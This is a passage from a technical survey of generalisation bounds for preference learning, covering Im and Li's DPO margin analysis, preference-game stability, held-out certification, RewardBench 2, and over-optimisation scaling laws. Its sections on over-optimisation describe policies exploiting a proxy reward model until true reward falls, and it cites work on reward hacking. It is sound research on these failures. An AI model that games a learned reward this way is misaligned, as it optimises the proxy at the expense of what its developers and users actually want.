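With $T$ steps and $m$ prompts, the suboptimality bound is of order $T^{-1/4}+m^{-1/2}$ for gradient ascent and $T^{-1/8}+m^{-1/2}$ for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step. Making the two terms equal takes $m^2$ steps of gradient ascent or $m^4$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. With 10,000 prompts, that means 100 million full-batch steps or $10^{16}$ stochastic ones. The guarantee applies to the step with the smallest full gradient, which takes a lot of computation to find, whereas developers normally keep the last step.

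Li and colleagues report that, in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, suboptimality scaled as $m^{-1/2}$ and fell as the number of steps grew. For exact optima, the direct argument implies that suboptimality can decline as slowly as $m^{-1/2}$ only if coverage improves more slowly than they assume.

Li and colleagues point out that their stability bound tightens with more training steps, whereas the standard non-convex bounds of Hardt and colleagues loosen. The difference arises because the reward is exact. Two runs on different prompts have no noise to fit, and both approach policies that agree with $\pi_{\theta^*}$ in every well-tested direction. The result therefore doesn't support training longer on noisy preference pairs, nor is it evidence against using a learned reward model.

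### Following the reward margin in DPO

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, do use preference pairs, and they analyse DPO after a limited number of gradient steps. In their theorem, each response is a single token. Training changes only the output layer, which turns the last hidden state $g(x)$ into token scores. The reward margin $r_j$ of pair $j$ is the implicit reward of the preferred token minus that of the rejected one. With very small gradient steps, and time in suitable units, it changes at the rate

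$$\frac{dr_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(-r_i)\,a_{ij}\;g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j).$$

The factor $\sigma(-r_i)$ is close to 1 for pairs that the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for pairs it has learned. The factor $a_{ij}$ is 2 if the two pairs prefer the same token over the same alternative, $-2$ if their preferences are reversed, and 0 if they share no token. Pairs with similar hidden states influence each other most. The margin of an unseen pair follows the same equation, so it rises with the margins of similar training pairs.

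To obtain a guarantee, Im and Li assume that the hidden states form clusters. Each of $K$ concepts has one cluster for statements that fit it and one for statements that contradict it. ($K$ now denotes the number of concepts, not the number of responses per prompt.) The two clusters are centred at $b+c$ and $b-c$, where $b$ is the same for all concepts and the unit vectors $c$ of different concepts are orthogonal. Within each cluster, the hidden states have a standard deviation of $v$ in each direction around the centre. All pairs in a cluster have the same label, and the training set contains $Q$ pairs from each cluster.

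For example, a model trained to be risk-averse should answer "Yes" when asked whether it would say that it prefers to play safe, and "No" when asked the same about a statement in favour of large risks. The second statement has both the opposite label and the opposite concept vector, so the two minus signs cancel and training on either statement raises the other's margin. If different concepts share no tokens and the noise is small, all margins initially grow at a rate of $\beta^2/K$, where $K$ is the number of concepts. Doubling the number of concepts therefore halves the speed of learning, even if the number of samples per concept stays the same.

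The theorem applies to training stopped at a time proportional to $K/\beta^2$, when every training margin lies between 0.027 and 1.1. Until then, every factor $\sigma(-r_i)$ stays between 1/4 and 1/2, so no pair dominates the sum or becomes negligible. This makes the equations tractable, but the guaranteed margin of 0.027 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.680.

Im and Li tested the predicted speed by fine-tuning all the weights of a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. They used Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that contradict it, and trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. Over the same number of steps, margins on training and test statements grew more slowly with more personas, as did accuracy. This agrees with the theory, but almost any theory would predict the same slowdown, because with a fixed batch size, adding personas leaves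 fewer examples of each per step. The experiment also measures only how quickly the model learns, so it doesn't show how large the generalisation gap is after training.

For responses of several tokens, Im and Li derive a similar equation with extra terms that depend on the model's current token probabilities. They do not prove a generalisation bound for that case.

### How many samples the DPO bound needs

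The simplified theorem bounds the error rate on new pairs by

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

With one concept, the bound falls below 1 only at about 5.6 billion samples per cluster, and with 16 concepts only at about 7.4 billion. The persona experiments had about 450 samples per cluster, which gives a bound of 188,000 even with a single concept. Collecting more data makes the bound larger until $Q$ reaches about 5.3 million.

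Much of this is due to the simplification. Let $Z$ be the largest number of times that any token appears across the clusters' preferred and rejected responses. The simplified bound allows $Z$ to grow with $Q$, while the appendix bound keeps it explicit:

$$2KQ^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(2+dv^2+\varepsilon v)}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{16v(Z+2)}.$$

With one concept and the largest $d$, $v$ and $Z$ that the main theorem allows, this falls below 1 at about 5.5 million samples per cluster. If $Z=2$, about 25,000 are enough. However, the theorem's probability of failure also depends on $Q$. According to the appendix formula, it falls below 5% only at about 150 million samples per cluster with the largest $Z$, and at about 120,000 with $Z=2$. These figures leave out a further term with an unspecified constant.

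Im and Li (2025) present their result as a scaling law for the number of values and samples in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, the NeurIPS version of the work. They still analyse reward margins over finitely many steps, and they emphasise how hard it is to learn many values at once. The figures above apply only to the 2024 theorem.

Even the tighter bound is far from the true error under the theorem's assumptions. The main theorem requires $v\le1/(4\sqrt Q)$, so at $Q=450$ the clusters' centres lie at least 85 standard deviations from the boundary between them. With a single concept, a trained model would almost never make a mistake. The condition also requires clusters to become narrower as the sample grows, but collecting more data does not change the distribution the data comes from.

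Real hidden states do not meet all of these conditions. Im and Li found that different personas in Llama 2 had high average similarity but were nearly orthogonal without their common part. This near-orthogonality supports their model, but the theorem limits the common part so strictly that the cosine similarity between concepts can be at most 0.2. All personas also share the tokens "Yes" and "No", so $Z$ is at least 16 with 16 personas, and the theorem requires about 105,000 samples per cluster.

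### Two separate stabilities in preference games

In RLHF and in preference games, a change in the data first changes the learned preferences and then the policy. In a preference game, two policies each produce a response, and a learned preference model gives the probability that one response beats the other. With a KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. At this equilibrium, the log-probability of each response equals, up to a constant, its reference log-probability plus $1/\beta$ times its average win rate against the equilibrium policy.

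*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proves that this equilibrium is stable against changes in the preference model. If no learned win rate changes by more than 0.01, the KL divergence between the old and new equilibria is at most $(0.01/\beta)^2$. This bound is 0.01 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 1 nat at $\beta=0.01$. The paper also allows players to give extra weight to bad outcomes, which replaces $\beta$ in the bound with $\beta-2\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ measures how much the risk adjustment distorts the game. At $\beta=0.1$, a distortion of 0.04 makes the bound 25 times larger.

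For changes in the data, the paper assumes that replacing one example changes no win rate by more than $\zeta$. Without the risk adjustment, the stability parameter of the equilibrium is then of order $\sqrt N\,\zeta/\beta$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With $N=100$ responses, $n=60{,}000$ pairs and $\beta=0.1$, and ignoring constants, the parameter is 0.0017 if $\zeta=1/n$ and 0.41 if $\zeta=1/\sqrt n$. For text, the bound is vacuous at either rate, because even ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000 make $\sqrt N$ larger than $10^{22}$.

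$\beta$ does not affect the preference model, so it cannot reduce $\zeta$. The linear reward model with a weight penalty is an example without the factor $\sqrt N$. With the earlier numbers, replacing one pair changes any score difference by at most 0.0033, whatever $\beta$ is. The exact RLHF policy divides score differences by $\beta$, so its log-odds between two responses change by at most 0.033 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.33 at $\beta=0.01$.

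### Noisy labels and when to stop

Im and Li's theorem assumes that all labels in a cluster agree, but their equation also helps to explain what happens when some do not. Suppose there is one concept with 450 samples per cluster, and 16% of the labels are wrong at random. At the start of training, the other pairs together contribute about 610, in units of $\beta^2/n$, to moving a mislabelled pair's margin away from its wrong label. To memorise that label, training would have to use the part of the pair's hidden state that is unique to it, which contributes at most about 0.3. The model therefore learns the majority preference first, and its loss on the mislabelled pairs rises.

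The combined force disappears when the margin of a correctly labelled pair reaches about 1.7, the log-odds of an 84% preference. After that, training mainly fits the individual labels, including the wrong ones, through the unique parts of the hidden states. The force on a mislabelled pair is then only about 0.5, so memorisation is more than 1,000 times slower than the initial learning. Stopping near a margin of 1.7 gives well-calibrated scores with little memorised noise. The theorem's stopping time comes earlier, before any margin exceeds 1.1.

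The time available for stopping depends on how many similar pairs the dataset contains. With five samples per cluster instead of 450, and the same amount of unique variation, initial learning is only about 13 times faster than memorisation. A dataset that covers many topics with a few pairs each therefore leaves less time between learning the common preference and fitting the noise, even if the total number of pairs is the same.

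## How the bounds compare with measured results

Most of the bounds above are vacuous for a large network trained on a realistic number of preference pairs. After training, a developer can get a much tighter guarantee by measuring the model's accuracy on pairs it was not trained on.

### What a held-out test certifies

If a developer sets aside 2,000 preference pairs, each from a different prompt, and uses them only after training has finished, the reward model is a fixed predictor and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. At 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within 0.03 of the true accuracy, whatever the size of the network. A measured error of 16% would therefore guarantee, at that confidence, a true error of at most 19%. The margin bound for a linear reward model, in its more favourable case, guaranteed only an error of at most 25% for a model whose true error was about 16%.

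Setting aside 2,000 of 60,000 pairs for the test raises a capacity term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ by only 1.7%. The developer can use the same test pairs to compare several models, as long as the test results do not influence how the models are trained. By the union bound, the margin of error grows from 0.03 for one model to 0.046 for 100 models and 0.066 for a million.

Logistic loss is harder to certify because a single pair can have a large loss. With scores clipped at $\tau=5$, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 0.30 nats, about as much as the excess risk of the untrained reference policy. An interval based on the measured spread of the losses is usually much narrower, about ±0.026 nats if their standard deviation is 0.6. However, this interval can be misleading if very large losses are too rare to appear in the test.

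The certificate covers only new pairs from the same distribution of prompts, responses and raters. To measure the effect of changing the raters, the InstructGPT researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. This 2.8-point drop is small, although the capacity bound for new raters was vacuous with about 40 labellers.

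### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of the six domains, the model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The best model averaged 84.1% across the six domains. It reached 98.4% when the wrong responses were off topic, but only 66.3% when the prompt contained a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter.

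Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which compares two responses at a time. The new format could account for much of this drop, because a model must now score the correct response above three wrong ones. A model that wins 90% of individual comparisons would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The drop therefore doesn't show how much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar prompts.

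Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from one language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The scores predicted the results of PPO training much less well. In tests with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to similar policies, about as good as one trained by DPO.

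Coverage helps to explain why accuracy matters more directly for best-of-$N$ selection. A response that scores higher than a share $u$ of the reference policy's responses becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the square of this ratio gives

$$1+\chi^2=\frac{N^2}{2N-1},$$

provided that there are no ties. For $N=16$ this is 8.3, so the average reward error is at most 2.9 times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. PPO can move much further from the reference, where average accuracy says less about the responses that matter.

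PPO's results also fell sharply when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. This agrees with the theory, since changing the prompts increases the coverage coefficient. But the largest drop occurred when the reward model and the policy started from different versions of a model. The coverage coefficient does not depend on the reward model's initial weights, so the theory does not predict this drop.

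### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from the reference. They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They trained a smaller proxy model on the gold model's preferences, then optimised responses against the proxy. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

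With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, they fitted the gold reward by

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $\log d=a/b-1$. Its position is very sensitive to the fit, since raising $a/b$ from 3 to 3.3 moves the peak from 55 to 99 nats.

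The early rise has roughly the shape of the upper bound $\sigma_r\sqrt{2D}$ on the gain from a divergence of $D$ nats. Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at a similar KL divergence. This agrees with the coverage bounds, which depend on how far the policy moves from the data and not on its number of parameters.

DPO shows a similar decline although it has no separate proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to GPT-4 win rates for DPO and related methods. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a curve that rises and falls without favouring the logarithm. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for a method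 without a reference policy, using the average implicit reward margin in place of $d$. That margin is not a distance between policies, so the fit does not test the coverage bounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats DPO's decline and RLHF's over-optimisation as the same phenomenon.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the number of preference pairs $n$ to this picture. In its model, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Only responses that appear in the comparisons can have a known advantage, and there are at most $2n$ of them. The expected gain is therefore at most

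$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. The researchers then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold reward was roughly a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while $\log n$ explained 99.0% and $\sqrt n$ explained 80.3%. The results therefore support slow growth more clearly than they support $\sqrt{\log n}$ in particular.

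With random Bradley–Terry labels, about a third of the labels changed, but the fits remained good, explaining 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. The gold rewards were visibly not normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined, so the pattern does not seem to depend closely on the assumption of normality.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of more comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the number of prompts grew from two to 1,000. Training made one pass through the data with 600 pairs per optimiser step, so the number of steps grew from one to 500. The slow growth could reflect the number of prompts or the amount of training as well as the number of comparisons.

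The theorem also does not explain the gains on new prompts. In its model, a comparison gives information only about the responses it includes. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so if their responses were all new too, no gain would be possible under the model. The proxies must have learned features that carry over between responses, which the model rules out.

### Whether coverage predicts the peak

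We can calculate a change-of-measure coverage bound for best-of-$N$ selection. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Suppose also that, under the reference policy, the standard deviation is 1 for the learned reward and 0.5 for the error. The bound then guarantees a true gain of at least the learned gain minus $0.5\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This lower bound is highest at about eight candidates, or 1.2 nats of KL divergence, and is negative by 64 candidates.

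In this example, the true reward is on average three quarters of the learned reward, so it keeps rising as $N$ grows. The coverage bound rises and then falls because it allows for the worst possible error, in which the reward model overrates exactly the responses that selection favours. The bound therefore gives an upper limit on the damage from over-optimisation but does not predict where the damage starts.

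The bound predicts that a better reward model allows more optimisation. Halving the error to 0.25 moves the bound's maximum from about eight candidates to about 24. This agrees in direction with the measured rise in peak reward with more data. To predict where the peak falls, a developer needs to know how the error is distributed among high-scoring responses, including whether it has heavy tails, and the coverage coefficient does not show this.

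### Ranking accuracy and longer DPO training

Chen and colleagues (2024) found that most published models trained on preferences had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets, meaning that they gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. This result does not contradict the DPO bounds, because they concern the implicit reward, not the probability of a response.

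A perfectly calibrated policy can still make the rejected response more likely than the preferred one, as in the earlier example with a 20-nat difference. If the reference policy's log-probability is $c$ nats higher for the rejected response, training makes the preferred response more likely only when the DPO loss on that pair falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, this threshold is 0.127, far below the initial loss of 0.693.

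Ackermann and colleagues later also found that longer DPO training can lower the quality of generated text. They generated 278,496 preference pairs for summarisation, but DPO produced better summaries after 100,000 pairs than after the full set. If training made only one pass, the later pairs were all new to the model, so memorised pairs cannot explain the decline. They suggest overfitting to the prompts as a possible cause but did not test it. A growing shift towards responses outside the data would also fit the result.

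Their comparison of DPO with RLHF gives no consistent winner. Measured by win rate against reference summaries, according to the gold model:

| Model | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% |

Only the first row averages several random seeds, and the last row uses GRPO instead of PPO. Even so, RLHF showed no reliable advantage, although in theory it needs less coverage. With small datasets, DPO did better than RLHF, the opposite of what one would expect if reward models need fewer pairs than policies. The earlier experiment with GPT-2 Large supported that expectation, but it measured accuracy on pairs, not the quality of the trained policy's text.

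### Preference tuning under domain shift

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of prompt and tested them on another. In their summarisation test, the preference data came from Reddit posts, and the new domain was news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written reference. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained only on Reddit data, the win rates were:

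| Training | Reddit | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain and that GRPO avoids this, but the three preference methods did almost equally well on news. DPO's generalisation gap is larger because it did much better on Reddit, and PPO's is negative because it did worse on Reddit than supervised fine-tuning alone. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of which policy is better in the new domain.

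The results also show how pessimistic bounds based on density ratios can be. The Reddit prompts contain no news articles, so the density ratio is infinite and the coverage bound gives no guarantee. Yet DPO on Reddit preferences raised the win rate on news by 22 percentage points. Some of what the model learned must apply to both kinds of text, which feature coverage allows for.

Another comparison separates the effect of the data's domain from that of its quality. A stronger model wrote new preferred responses for either the Reddit or the news prompts, and DPO then trained a model on the resulting pairs. The win rate on news was 62.9% with the Reddit pairs, 78.5% with the news pairs, and 77.1% with only a tenth of the news pairs. The domain of the data mattered far more than its quantity, as the theory predicts when the main source of error is poor coverage rather than sample size.

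The judge may overstate the benefit of the news pairs. About 10% of the summaries from models trained on them followed the same template, compared with 0.2% of human summaries, and the judge did not penalise this. Results differed on other tasks. When models trained on engineering questions answered cooking questions, win rates hardly changed, although a judge instructed to penalise an engineer's style scored them three to four points lower.

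### How researchers set β

Recent experiments use values of $\beta$ for which the theoretical limits on the density ratio are very large:

| Experiment | Method | β | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 0.05 and 0.0325 | Reward model |
| Ackermann and colleagues, Pythia 1B and 2.8B | PPO | 0.05 | Reward model |
| Ackermann and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | PPO | 0.1 | Reward model |
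| Ackermann and colleagues, Pythia 6.9B | GRPO | 0.1 | Reward model |

For rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum at $\beta=0.05$ can make a response up to 500 million times as likely as it is under the reference policy. PPO does not usually reach that optimum. Malik and colleagues used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$ and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, so slow training and early stopping also limited how far the policy moved.

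These values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling both $\beta$ and all rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. GRPO also changes the reward scale, since it divides rewards by their standard deviation among the responses to each prompt. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 has roughly the same effect as a $\beta$ of 0.01 with the original rewards.

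Researchers generally choose $\beta$ by trying several values. Ackermann and colleagues tested four values for DPO and found that 0.1 worked best. For PPO with Pythia 1B, they found that 0.03 gave a higher gold reward than the 0.05 used in their main experiments. Using the theoretical choice, $\beta=s/\sqrt{2D}$, would require knowing the reward error $s$ on responses the policy has not yet produced.

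They also replaced the reference policy with the current policy during training, which weakens the KL penalty's pull towards the original model. With the reward model unchanged, this raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Their full method, which also retrains the reward model, reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from the original model, although this comparison used one random seed. The bias from the original penalty seems to have hurt performance more than limiting reward error helped.

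It is less clear whether the penalty improves the trade-off between true reward and divergence. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Lambert claims in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. The theory supports Gao and colleagues' finding of a higher proxy reward, because the exact solution to the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward for its divergence. The theory does not imply a higher true reward, because the penalty does not correct the reward model.

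Some recipes for reasoning tasks, such as DAPO (Yu et al., 2025) for mathematics, use no KL penalty. A rule checks whether the final answer is correct, and the policy trains on fresh samples of its own responses. If the checker is accurate, the reward error is zero, and the bound $s^2/(2\beta)+\beta D$ reduces to the bias $\beta D$, which is smallest at $\beta=0$. The success of these recipes is therefore consistent with the theory, but it gives no reason to drop the penalty when a learned reward model can be wrong.

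### Coverage coefficients of trained policies

Most of the bounds on policy value depend on the coverage coefficient, but none of these experiments reports it for a policy trained by RLHF or DPO. However, if the measured KL divergence is $D$, the coefficient $1+\chi^2$ must be at least $e^D$. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the coefficient is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses.

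In the earlier summarisation experiment, DPO moved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model 44.9 nats from its reference policy. $1+\chi^2$ relative to the reference policy's responses was therefore at least $3\times10^{19}$, so the change-of-measure bound multiplies the root-mean-square reward error by at least 5.6 billion. The policy still won 42.2% of comparisons with reference summaries, so its actual reward error must have been far below what the bound allows.

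The practical version of importance weighting shows the same difficulty. Ackermann and colleagues capped each pair's weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no pair had a weight above 1.0023. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely kept a weight of about 0.9. The retrained reward model therefore used almost the same pair weights as the original, so its benefit does not test the theorem's full correction. When they removed the cap and tried exponents up to 0.03, the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

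Experiments with a gold model could measure the reward error that the bounds are meant to limit. The gold and learned models can score the same responses from the trained policy. The reward error on that policy is the average difference between their scores, after the scales are aligned and the constant for each prompt is removed. Comparing this error with the error on the original pairs would show how much it grows as the policy changes, with no need to estimate the density ratios.
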